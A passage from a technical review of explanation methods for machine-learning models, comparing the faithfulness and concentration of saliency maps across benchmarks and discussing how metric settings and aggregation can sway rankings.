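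Another test by Klein and colleagues also suggests that scores on the criteria can change independently. They added SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which combine the maps of several noisy copies of an input, to five of the methods. SmoothGrad made the maps noticeably more concentrated, but neither technique substantially improved faithfulness, contrary to what Hooker and colleagues had found with ROAR.

### Why LRP and Expected Gradients came out at opposite ends

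Klein and colleagues explain LRP's results by its tendency to credit very few features. It leaves out some features that matter, which lowers its faithfulness, but crediting so few improves its scores on the concentration metrics. Truncating map A of the four-feature model has the same effect.

The explanation is plausible, but it may not apply to every form of LRP. The method has several rules for dividing a unit's share among its inputs, and Klein and colleagues used different rules for convolutional networks and transformers. On transformers, LRP no longer conserves the total as it passes the output back, and it tied for last in faithfulness out of 17 methods. On convolutional networks it tied for eleventh out of 14, so the conflict remained but was less extreme. Klein and colleagues note that a different rule would change the size of the set, but that the choice of rule has to be tuned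 for each input.

LRP's low faithfulness also conflicts with earlier results. Samek and colleagues found that LRP clearly beat plain gradients on region perturbation. On the same type of metric in LATEC, gradients ranked 14th and LRP 15th. The two studies used different networks, LRP rules and block sizes, so each result could be right for its own setting.

LRP ranked between 11th and 16th on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics and first on the other, "sufficiency". This metric, in the version by Dasgupta and colleagues, checks whether inputs with similar explanations get the same label. Klein and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, warn that it works poorly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because a sample of 50 or 100 photographs will rarely include several from the same class.

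The benchmark results do not explain why Expected Gradients maps are so spread out, but one likely reason is the baseline. Integrated Gradients with a single baseline can leave whole regions of a map at zero, as it did for the fracture in the X-ray. Expected Gradients uses many baselines, and nearly every pixel differs from at least some of them and so gets a little credit. If so, part of the difference in concentration reflects how each method defines a missing pixel rather than how many pixels the network uses.

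### Results for volumes and point clouds

The pattern changes with the kind of data. Each table cell gives the average faithfulness rank, followed by the average concentration rank. Only 14 methods were ranked on point clouds, so the worst possible rank there is 14.

| Method | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 12.5 / 1.0 | 13.0 / 1.7 | 9.4 / 5.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.7 / 17.0 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 8.0 / 10.3 |
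| DeepLIFT | 7.5 / 2.0 | 7.2 / 4.0 | 5.8 / 1.3 |
| Input times gradient | 7.1 / 4.3 | 5.8 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 2.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 / 6.7 | 8.8 / 11.7 | 5.2 / 8.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 / 14.3 | 8.8 / 11.7 | 7.0 / 9.3 |

LRP had the worst average faithfulness rank on both volumes and point clouds, so its weakness is not limited to images. Expected Gradients was no longer last for concentration on either type of data. DeepLIFT did well on both faithfulness and concentration throughout.

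On volumes, the correlation between the two average ranks is again close to zero. On point clouds it is about 0.5, so the more concentrated methods tended to be more faithful. With 14 methods this could be due to chance, but it is not evidence of a trade-off.

LIME ranked last in faithfulness on images but first on point clouds. Klein and colleagues suggest that LIME suits point clouds because they have fewer features than images. That may be part of the reason, but LIME again used only ten altered inputs, this time to explain about a thousand points. A linear model fitted to ten outputs can contain only a little information about a thousand features, so LIME's first place is a reason to doubt the faithfulness ranking for point clouds, or at least to check it against random maps.

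Within one kind of data, the rankings were fairly stable across datasets and networks. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, which depend more than the other methods on the network's internal layers. Results on other photographs can therefore help someone choose a method for medical photographs, but results on three-dimensional scans are much less useful for that choice.

### Compact maps with poor concentration scores

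The metrics ranked LRP's speckled maps as simpler than Grad-CAM's, although Grad-CAM usually marks one or two smooth patches and most people would call its maps simpler. Grad-CAM's average concentration rank on images was 12.0, and that of its variant Grad-CAM++ was 14.0. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers of a transformer, averaged 15.7.

Klein and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and attribute it to the metrics, which treat every pixel separately and therefore count a solid patch as thousands of features. They add that the original papers tested these metrics on small images such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, where a patch covers far fewer pixels.

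Klein and colleagues probably also widened the gap in LATEC by keeping only positive attributions, which they did to treat all methods alike. Discarding negative values tends to raise the Gini index of maps that contain them. This benefits input times gradient and DeepLIFT, which usually produce many negative values, but not attention maps, which have none.

LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients each had the same rank on all three concentration metrics. This agreement is not evidence that the metrics are right, because they use the same numbers and leave out the same thing, so they would agree even if none of them matched what people find simple. Klein and colleagues recommend either developing new metrics or going back to careful user studies.

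Comparing only coarse maps avoids the problem of resolution. Caicedo and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, their own method and Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern of variation in a layer's feature maps and ignores which class the network is being asked about. It had by far the most concentrated maps. On a network called ResNet-18, the results for two datasets were:

| Dataset | Method | Concentration | Score for removing patches |
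|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 0.258 | 0.629 |
| CIFAR-10 | Eigen-CAM | 0.617 | 0.647 |
| TinyImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.404 | 0.718 |
| TinyImageNet | Eigen-CAM | 0.695 | 0.632 |

Higher scores are better in both columns. Eigen-CAM was more concentrated on both datasets. It was slightly more faithful on one but clearly less faithful on the other. It had the lowest faithfulness score in ten of the twelve combinations of network and dataset. Caicedo and colleagues conclude that concentration describes the shape of an explanation and does not show whether it is correct.

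### How often the faithfulness metrics agreed

An average rank of 7.5 can mean that every metric ranked a method near the middle, or that half ranked it first and half ranked it last. To distinguish these cases, Klein and colleagues tested, for each method, network and dataset, whether the ranks from different metrics were significantly closer together than random ranks would be.

The ranks for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP passed the test in a large majority of cases on image data. The ranks for occlusion, input times gradient, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (another relative of Grad-CAM) passed in only about 27%. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time at the significance level used. The 27% covers all three criteria, and the concentration metrics almost always agreed, so it probably overstates the agreement about faithfulness. The faithfulness ranks for occlusion never passed.

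This adds to the studies that examined only the reliability of faithfulness metrics, because it shows that whether the metrics disagree depends on the saliency method. KernelSHAP scored badly on images under all the metrics, so an evaluator who used only one would probably have reached the same verdict. For occlusion, the verdict depends on which metric the evaluator uses.

Klein and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how the metrics work. Occlusion ranked third on region perturbation, which also replaces patches. It ranked much lower on metrics that change a few pixels at a time, placing 16th on pixel flipping, 15th on deletion and 12th on insertion. Occlusion gives similar values to all the pixels in a patch, so those values cannot be used to decide which pixels to change first.

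The metrics also fall into families that tend to rank methods alike. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion form one family, and faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate form another. ROAD and the monotonicity metric by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez were negatively correlated with these families. Klein and colleagues point out that both address known weaknesses of the older metrics, such as the unfamiliar images that pixel flipping creates.

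They take this as a reason to include many different metrics. It is also a problem for their average, which weights every metric equally. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion together count three times as much as ROAD. If ROAD corrects an error that the other three share, the error still affects the average more than the correction does. A method's average rank therefore depends partly on how many metrics of each type researchers have published.

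A method's average rank can hide large differences between metrics, which the standard deviation partly reveals. On images, DeepLIFT and LRP attention, a method that filters a transformer's attention weights by relevance, both had an average faithfulness rank of 7.5. DeepLIFT's ranks had a standard deviation of 3.4, while those of LRP attention had a standard deviation of 6.0, more than the 4.9 expected from random ranks. Describing both methods as slightly better than average would be fair for DeepLIFT but misleading for LRP attention, which came first on pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD, and 16th or 17th on three other metrics.

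### A news text and a known function

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez ran a much smaller comparison, using the original effective complexity, which does run the model. Integrated Gradients had the best effective complexity on their news excerpt, but their monotonicity metric gave a different winner:

| Method | Effective complexity (lower is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
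| Gradient | 17 | 0.00 |
| Input times gradient | 13 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 0.20 |

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez take this to mean that Integrated Gradients found the best group of words but was less accurate about individual words. Both can be true when words interact.

The evidence for this reading is weak because it comes from one text. Two unrelated rankings of 25 words would typically have a correlation of about 0.2 above or below zero. The gap between 0.35 and 0.20 could therefore be chance, and even the better score is low.

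On the test function with a known formula, the two metrics agreed much more closely. Monotonicity was 0.99 for gradients, 0.82 for input times gradient, 0.59 for Integrated Gradients and 0.12 for random attributions. Integrated Gradients also came third and random attributions last on effective complexity, as expected of a score that depends on a good ranking.

### Tabular data

The number of features in an explanation is a better measure of how much a reader has to take in for tables than for images, where readers can group pixels and recognise patches. The benchmark by Sithakoul and colleagues covers about 50 tabular datasets. They explained up to 1,000 predictions per dataset, repeated this with five random seeds, and counted how often each method came first on a metric.

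For neural networks, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling was the most faithful on four of the six faithfulness metrics: faithfulness correlation, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a removal curve. It came first on each of these in at least 59% of cases, while no other method exceeded 12%. Plain gradients most often scored best on infidelity, and Shapley sampling, DeepLIFT and LIME scored best on monotonicity almost equally often.

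LIME was the most concentrated, coming first on the Gini index in 73% of cases and on entropy in 62%. With XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, it came first on both every time, though against only two other methods. The Diamonds dataset shows the size of the difference for a neural network:

| Method | Gini index | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.728 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.436 | 0.773 |
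| Integrated Gradients | 0.465 | 0.838 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.884 |

With nine features, the highest possible Gini index is 0.89, so LIME's score means it put nearly all the weight on one or two of them. This made LIME less faithful, but the other methods again show no consistent trade-off between concentration and faithfulness. Shapley sampling, for example, was both more concentrated and more faithful than KernelSHAP.

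Sithakoul and colleagues say they expected LIME to do well on concentration because it fits a sparse linear model, one that sets many coefficients to zero. A later benchmark, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this sparsity accounts for most of LIME's advantage. It compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation (occlusion applied to the columns of a table) on 32 classification datasets with logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models. Its version of LIME used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them exactly zero.

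With this change, LIME's maps were only slightly more concentrated than KernelSHAP's. Pereira and colleagues grouped their results by model accuracy. In the most accurate group, on examples that all three models classified correctly, the average entropies correspond to about 67 equally weighted features for LIME, 89 for KernelSHAP and 10 for feature ablation. The claim that LIME gives concise explanations is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of regression.

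Feature ablation also had the best faithfulness estimate, averaging between 0.81 and 0.94 across the accuracy groups, so it appeared to lead on both criteria. KernelSHAP averaged 0.28 to 0.57, and LIME was mostly between 0 and 0.3.

The faithfulness half of that result is nearly circular. Feature ablation scores each feature by how much the model's output falls when that feature is removed, and the faithfulness estimate checks those scores against the same kind of falls. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and recommend a removal curve as a fairer test. On that metric, feature ablation was still the best in nine of the ten accuracy groups for correctly classified examples, but never by more than about 0.01.

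The concentration result is more convincing. Tree models often leave many columns unused. Replacing an unused column doesn't change the prediction, so feature ablation gives it an attribution of exactly zero. KernelSHAP estimated its attributions from 200 samples, and on a table with many columns, the estimation error would give small nonzero values to unused columns. If this is the cause, feature ablation's attributions are more concentrated because they are less noisy, and concentration and accuracy improve together.

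The entropy scores also tended to be higher for datasets with more features. The datasets had from 4 to 1,776 features, and the correlation between a dataset's average entropy and its number of features was 0.71.

The most faithful method differs between tabular benchmarks. Shapley sampling scored best in the benchmark by Sithakoul and colleagues, and feature ablation scored best in the one by Pereira and colleagues. Caicedo and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with KernelSHAP and their own method on nine tabular datasets, and Integrated Gradients scored best or joint best on all nine. The studies tested different sets of methods, which explains some of the difference. But each winner also resembles the metric used to score it. Shapley sampling removes groups of features, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. Integrated Gradients measures change from a baseline, and Caicedo and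 colleagues scored it by setting features to a baseline. On images, occlusion similarly resembles region perturbation, the metric on which it did best.

### Reporting several scores

The safest practice is to keep the criteria apart, because a combined score depends on arbitrary weights. LRP and Expected Gradients on images show how much. There are two natural ways to average their ranks:

| Method | Each criterion counts equally | Each metric counts equally |
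|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| LRP | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 11.4 | 8.1 |

LRP ranks above Expected Gradients when the two criteria have equal weight, but below it when all 14 metrics have equal weight, because 11 of them measure faithfulness. Neither weighting is better justified than the other. DeepLIFT ranks above both methods under either weighting, which is a better reason to prefer it than any single combined score.

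Within each criterion, Klein and colleagues advise using metrics that work in different ways and reporting the spread of the ranks alongside the average. When the spread is large, the evaluator should look at the individual metrics before drawing a conclusion. This is good advice, but the evaluator can't tell from a large spread which metric to believe. As Shanklin and colleagues argue, that depends on which claim the explanation is supposed to make.

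Ranks also need to be reported with some of the original scores. Sithakoul and colleagues report how often each method came first and how often it came in the top two, because the leading scores were sometimes almost equal. Publishing the scores and their variation between seeds is even more informative.

A report should also give the settings of both the methods and the metrics. What a benchmark measured depended on whether it used 10 samples or 200, ridge regression or a sparse model, and positive values or all values. Klein and colleagues tuned some metrics when the scores barely separated the methods. They did this before computing any rankings, so they could not favour a particular winner, but the tuning may still make the methods look more different than they are.

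Some method ranks first even if all of them are poor, so a ranking needs a reference point. Klein and colleagues say LATEC compares methods with one another and does not test whether any is faithful in absolute terms. Random attributions can serve as a simple reference point. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez included them for their test function, and Sithakoul and colleagues drew random values from the same range as a method's own attributions. If a method's faithfulness score is no better than the random values' score, its rank means very little, however concentrated its maps are.

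## Optimising an explanation or a model for these scores

Some researchers optimise a score by changing the explanation while keeping the model fixed, for example by combining several saliency maps. Others train a different model whose explanations score better. An evaluator can also keep both fixed and adjust the test settings until a preferred method scores best.

### Combining maps to lower their entropy

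Attribution methods often disagree. Bhatt and colleagues show that averaging their maps as a compromise can produce a map far less concentrated than the originals. For example, if one method returns (−1, 0) and another returns (0, 1), each map has an entropy of 0. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two features.

They propose two procedures that combine maps without this effect:

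- **Stepwise moves.** The procedure starts from each original map and moves towards the average, changing one feature at a time and keeping a change only if it lowers the entropy. It also starts from the average and moves towards each original map. It returns the map with the lowest entropy that it reaches.
- **Region shrinking.** The procedure takes every pair of maps, finds the weighted average of the two with the lowest entropy, and repeats this with the resulting maps.

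Neither procedure can return a map with a higher entropy than the most concentrated original, but both can reduce entropy for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose two methods return (7, 2, 1) and (7, 1, 2), each with an entropy of 0.80. Starting from the first map, the stepwise procedure lowers the second feature to the average of the two maps, 1.5, but leaves the third at 1 because raising it would increase the entropy. The result, (7, 1.5, 1), has an entropy of 0.75 but attributes only 9.5 units of output, whereas both original maps attributed 10. This bias towards low estimates for weak features resembles the deliberate exaggeration that turned map A into map C.

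Region shrinking has a different limitation. If all the attributions are positive, a weighted average of two maps never has a lower entropy than both of them, so the procedure returns the most concentrated original. It can improve on the originals only when two methods give a feature opposite signs. For example, the average of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (3, 0), which has an entropy of 0. The second feature counts for the prediction in one map and against it in the other, but the combined map shows it as irrelevant.

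Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate both procedures on one image of a handwritten 4. The most concentrated single method, DeepLIFT, had an entropy of 3.69, equivalent to about 40 equally weighted pixels. Stepwise moves reduced this to 36 pixels and region shrinking to 25. They did not measure the faithfulness of the combined maps. They prove that the error of a plain average is no larger than the average error of the original maps, but the proof does not cover the low-entropy maps, and a plain average can still have a larger error than the best single method.

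They also tried combining explanations of different inputs. To explain a prediction for one patient, this method averages the Shapley values of the most similar patients in the data, giving closer ones more weight. The explanations became more robust on three tabular datasets. Entropy fell slightly on two of them but rose from 2.33 to 2.61 on intensive-care records. They report no faithfulness scores for this method either, although such scores matter most here because an average over similar patients will miss whatever the model did differently for the patient in question.

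### Weighting methods by their scores

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, combine attribution maps using a new set of weights for each prediction. They choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise the combined map's infidelity, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, or the sum of the two. Both scores are squared errors, so standard software can find the best weights efficiently.

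Averaging works well when methods make opposite errors. Suppose two methods explain the four-feature model as (5, 3, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3, 1). When features are removed one at a time, each explanation has an infidelity of 0.5. Their average is map A, which has an infidelity of 0. Decker and colleagues prove that, in general, the infidelity of the combined map is the weighted average of the individual infidelities minus a term that grows with the disagreement between the methods.

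Concentration does not behave this way. Map A, the more accurate map, has a Gini index of 0.25, while the two original maps have 0.35 and 0.15, so it is less concentrated than one of them. Decker and colleagues suggest that their framework could also handle concentration, though their main experiments cover only robustness and faithfulness. Their proposed measure caps each attribution at a threshold, squares the results and adds them up, and lower scores are better. But with a threshold of 0.5, the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0.25 and their average scores 0.5, so the guarantee fails for this measure.

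Those experiments used 50 random perturbations to choose the weights and 200 new ones to score the result. The table shows the faithfulness scores for ImageNet photographs on the ResNet-18 network.

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method on each metric | 2.916 | 0.459 |
| Plain average of seven methods | 2.928 | 0.444 |
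| Weights tuned for robustness | 2.956 | 0.415 |
| Weights tuned for infidelity | 2.595 | 0.481 |

Tuning for infidelity improved both faithfulness scores on all five networks tested, but the two criteria, infidelity and robustness, sometimes conflicted. Weights tuned for robustness had worse infidelity than a plain average on the three convolutional networks, though not on the two transformers. Weights tuned for infidelity were less stable than a plain average on four of the five networks in the robustness test. Minimising the sum of the scores for the two criteria gave better results than the plain average on both.

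ROAD is a more independent check, because Decker and colleagues did not tune any weights for it. On ResNet-18, removing the top 10% of pixels lowered the class score by 2.66 for the map tuned for infidelity, 3.09 for guided backpropagation alone and 3.36 for the map tuned for robustness. The map with the best infidelity therefore did worse on ROAD than guided backpropagation, one of the methods it combined.

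The robust map's success should be interpreted with caution. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method, so the robust map probably relied on it heavily. But guided backpropagation produces much the same maps when the network's weights are random, and a method that is partly insensitive to the model will naturally be stable.

In another experiment, Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and how strongly they favoured sparse explanations. The optimised combination gave the sparser versions much more weight when the object in the photograph was small than when it was large. This difference came from faithfulness and robustness, because the objective included no concentration score. The result suggests that one fixed level of sparseness is wrong for many images.

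### Masks that keep as little as possible

Another approach searches directly for the smallest region that preserves the output. Decker and colleagues mention work by Dabkowski and Gal (2017) and by Fong and colleagues (2019) among explanation methods based on optimisation. A simple version gives each feature a mask value $m_i$ between 0 (replaced by the baseline) and 1 (kept) and minimises

$$f(x) - f(x_m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

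Here $x_m$ is the masked input. The first term is the drop in output, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each feature kept. In the four-feature model, keeping a feature is worthwhile only if it contributes more than $\lambda$. The mask therefore keeps the first three features when $\lambda$ is 1.5 and the first two when it is 2.5.

This objective rewards sufficiency and small size but ignores comprehensiveness, so when either of two features is enough, the mask keeps one of them arbitrarily. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation are not very informative here, because a mask value of 1 means only that a feature was kept.

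Optimising a flexible mask can produce a pattern of scattered pixels that makes the model predict the right class but doesn't resemble the evidence in the photograph. Requiring the mask to be smooth makes this less likely, but the best smooth mask may be much larger than the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the prediction.

### How hard the smallest set is to find

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study how hard it is to compute sufficient sets of features. They call a set sufficient if the predicted class stays the same, with at least a chosen probability, when the features in the set keep their values and the others vary at random. The ideal is the smallest sufficient set. An easier goal is a set that stops being sufficient if any of its members are left out.

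A natural way to reach the easier goal is to start with all the features and remove them one at a time while the set remains sufficient. This can stop too early. Suppose a model answers "yes" when two features are equal, and each feature independently has a 10% chance of being 1. The input is (1, 1), and the required probability is 80%:

| Features kept | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
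| Either one alone | 10% |
| Neither | 82% |

The procedure stops with both features still included, because removing either one alone fails the test. But removing both passes, since the model answers "yes" to most inputs anyway. To find this smaller set, an algorithm would have to consider removing groups of features, and the number of groups doubles with each extra feature.

Bassan and colleagues prove that for neural networks and tree ensembles, no efficient algorithm can always reach even the easier goal unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Unless P = NP, there is also no efficient algorithm that guarantees a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. This holds even when the removed features take their values from a single data point, that is, one fixed baseline.

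The problem becomes easier if one set of features has to preserve predictions on average across a dataset. Adding a feature then never reduces the average probability of keeping the prediction, so removing features one at a time works. But a set chosen for the whole dataset does not explain an individual prediction.

These results also apply to effective complexity. An evaluator can easily compute it for a given map by working down the ranking, but it is hard to know how much lower the score would be with the best possible ranking. The proofs concern the worst case, so the problem may be easier for many real networks.

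### Training a network to produce explanations

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a second neural network to produce attribution vectors. They first explain thousands of inputs with up to 14 existing methods and remove near-duplicate maps. They then score the remaining maps on ten faithfulness metrics and discard any that fall in roughly the bottom fifth on any metric. The new network learns to imitate the rest. Later in training, the objective shifts towards matching sums of attributions to changes in the model's output, which is essentially faithfulness correlation.

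Once trained, the DeepFaith network explains an ImageNet photograph in about 3 milliseconds, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients. DeepFaith had the best average rank on the ten metrics in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and tied for best in the other two.

A method can have a good average rank and still do poorly on some metrics. On retinal scans classified by a transformer, DeepFaith had an average rank of 3.4 out of 15 methods, ahead of KernelSHAP at 4.2. But it came first on only one metric, insertion, and tenth on the faithfulness estimate. Some of the ten metrics also measure nearly the same thing. In this task, each method's scores on region perturbation and deletion add up to almost exactly 1, so a method that does well on one also does well on the other, and the average counts the same result twice.

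Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible correlation for every collection of feature subsets would also be the best on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such an explanation exists, and when features interact, it may not. Consider $f = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of 0:

| Features removed | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 |
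| $x_3$ and $x_4$ | 1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 2 |
| $x_2$ and $x_4$ | 2 |

Removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ does more damage than removing $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $x_3$ must have a larger attribution than $x_2$. But removing $x_2$ and $x_4$ does more damage than removing $x_3$ and $x_4$, so $x_2$ must have a larger attribution than $x_3$. No attribution vector can satisfy both. The proof covers only models where a single map can satisfy all the faithfulness metrics, so it does not resolve the conflicts between them.

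The evaluation also favours DeepFaith, because Guo and colleagues scored it on the same ten metrics they had used to select its training examples. LIME and KernelSHAP, two of the methods it was compared with, had only ten samples per explanation. Guo and colleagues describe DeepFaith's maps as sharply focused but do not report a concentration score.

After training, the explainer network produces explanations without querying the model. It predicts a good explanation based on the inputs it saw in training, so its explanation for an unusual loan applicant could be wrong even if its average scores are excellent. If the lender updates the model, the explanations will describe the old one until someone retrains the explainer.

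Other explainers leave faithfulness out of their training objective. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained one for a language model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. Its objective combines sparseness, stability and similarity to a weighted average of six methods. They also tried a version based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity in terms of features meant to have one meaning each. For patients with Alzheimer's, this version improved the main stability score from 5.05 to 1.62 (lower is better) but reduced sparseness from 0.42 to 0.27. Neither score measures whether the explanations became more accurate.

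### Training a model that is easier to explain

Chalasani and colleagues change the model itself through adversarial training, which is normally a defence against inputs altered slightly to fool a network. At each step, the procedure alters the training example in the most damaging way it can, changing each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, and then trains the model on the altered example.

For a model with one layer, they can work out why this produces concentrated explanations. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the model's score be $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Ordinary training minimises a loss $g(-y\sum_i w_i x_i)$, which is lower when the score agrees with the label. The most damaging change moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts most, so the loss becomes

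$$g\Big(\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| - y\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

Adversarial training penalises every weight, because the adversary can exploit it. Let $a_i$ be the average of $y x_i$, which measures how strongly feature $i$ is associated with the label. Chalasani and colleagues show that if the feature's weight is positive and the feature is independent of the others within each class, the average change in the weight is at most a positive number times $a_i - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, training pushes the weight towards zero if $a_i = 0.05$, but the feature can keep a large weight if $a_i = 0.5$. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so many weak features can keep sizeable weights.

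In a one-layer model, the Integrated Gradients attribution of a feature is proportional to its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline, so smaller weights lead to smaller attributions. Chalasani and colleagues also prove that for these models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for unstable explanations. Robustness and concentration can therefore improve together.

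The proofs do not cover deeper networks, so these were tested by experiment. The experiments compared adversarial training with L1 regularisation, a standard technique that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table shows the changes relative to ordinary training, with explanations computed by Integrated Gradients. The image models are convolutional networks, and the tabular models have one layer.

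| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy loss | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave a much larger gain for a smaller loss of accuracy. On the tabular data, L1 regularisation did nearly as well, as one would expect if small weights are the cause. In the image networks, L1 regularisation shrank the weights but did not concentrate the attributions much, so adversarial training must work differently there. DeepSHAP explanations of the two simpler image datasets showed similar gains, so the effect does not depend on Integrated Gradients.

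These gains apply to the retrained model and do not help explain the original one. If retraining turns $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ into $4x_1 + 3x_2$, the map (4, 3, 0, 0) explains the new model perfectly, and its Gini index is 0.54 instead of 0.25. As an explanation of the old model, the same map leaves out 3 of the 10 units of output, so a lender who still makes decisions with the old model cannot use it to explain them.

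If the lender switches to the new model, the shorter explanation is accurate, but the simplification makes the model's decisions worse. Accuracy on the whole test set may not fully show how much worse, because $a_i$ is an average over all the data. A feature that matters a lot for a few applicants can look weak on average, and training may remove it.

Chalasani and colleagues report no faithfulness scores in their main results. This matters little for a one-layer model, because Integrated Gradients gives the exact contributions to its score. For the image networks, the higher Gini index could mean that the network uses fewer pixels or that Integrated Gradients describes it less accurately. Scoring the faithfulness of both networks' explanations would help distinguish these possibilities.

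### Choosing the settings that make a method win

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that an evaluator can change which explanation method scores best without changing the model or the explanations. They scored LRP, gradients and KernelSHAP by the area under the removal curve, varying the number of pixels removed at each step, the replacement values and whether to normalise the attributions. The options, all common in published research, gave 18 combinations.

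On MNIST, changing the replacement from random noise to blurring changed which method scored best. With noise, gradients scored best (20.23, where lower is better) and LRP worst (25.19). With blurring, LRP scored best (19.31), and gradients scored 22.96.

They then searched for the settings that most favoured each method over its rivals. On a dataset of chest X-rays, every method could win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
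|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. The area covers all the removal steps, so removing 14 pixels at a time instead of 28 doubles the number of steps and roughly doubles the scores. When Wickstrøm and colleagues tuned the settings for LRP alone, its score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, but part of that improvement could come from having fewer steps.

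The search did not always succeed. On ImageNet, gradients won with the usual settings and in all three attempts at manipulation. But settings chosen to favour KernelSHAP reduced its deficit from 3.79 to 0.45, and a reader who saw only those results might conclude that the methods were equally good.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. If three methods were equally good and the 18 combinations gave independent results, each method would have a more than 99.9% chance of winning at least once. The chance is lower in practice because the results are related, but a researcher who tries many settings and reports the most convincing one can still produce a winner by accident. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) counts both adjusting evaluation settings and optimising explanations for particular metrics as manipulation, intentional or not.

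An evaluator can also adjust the attribution methods, for example by giving a favoured method more samples than the others or by choosing a sparse version of LIME.

### Safeguards

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages each method's rank over every reasonable combination of settings. A method can do well only if it performs consistently. Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41, where lower is better.

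A method's average rank can differ sharply from its rank under selected settings. On ImageNet, gradients won with the usual settings and in every attempt at manipulation, but they had the worst average rank of the three methods. They must therefore have lost under many of the other combinations of settings.

Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that averaging has its own weaknesses. It requires much more computation, and the ranks depend on which methods are in the comparison. Someone also has to decide which settings are reasonable, so an evaluator could still manipulate the result by choosing which ones to include. And if half the settings use a replacement that creates unrealistic images, half of the average comes from a flawed test. To make results easier to compare, Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest a public database of standardised benchmark scores.

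Shanklin and colleagues recommend justifying the test by the purpose of the explanation, which avoids this problem. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by using the purpose to rule out unsuitable settings and then averaging over those that remain.

If evaluators fixed the settings before computing any scores, they could not choose them to suit the results. They should also test an optimised explanation with at least one metric that works differently from those used to optimise it. Decker and colleagues found the weakness of the map they had tuned for infidelity only by testing it with ROAD.

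## Testing the metrics on models whose reasoning is known

Fixing the settings in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing a winner but does not show that the metric works. To test a metric, researchers can take a model whose use of its features is known, write down the correct explanation, and check whether the metric scores it above wrong ones. The model $f = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ provides a small test of this kind, with map A as the correct explanation. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation rank map A first, the removal curve ties it with map C, and the Gini index and entropy rank it last.

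The Gini index and entropy do not depend on the model, so they can identify the correct map only when it is the most concentrated candidate. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

### Linear models and decision trees

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) used sparse linear models as their standard of faithfulness. They trained the models on handwritten digits with L1 regularisation, which sets many weights to zero. The correct attribution of a pixel is its weight multiplied by its value.

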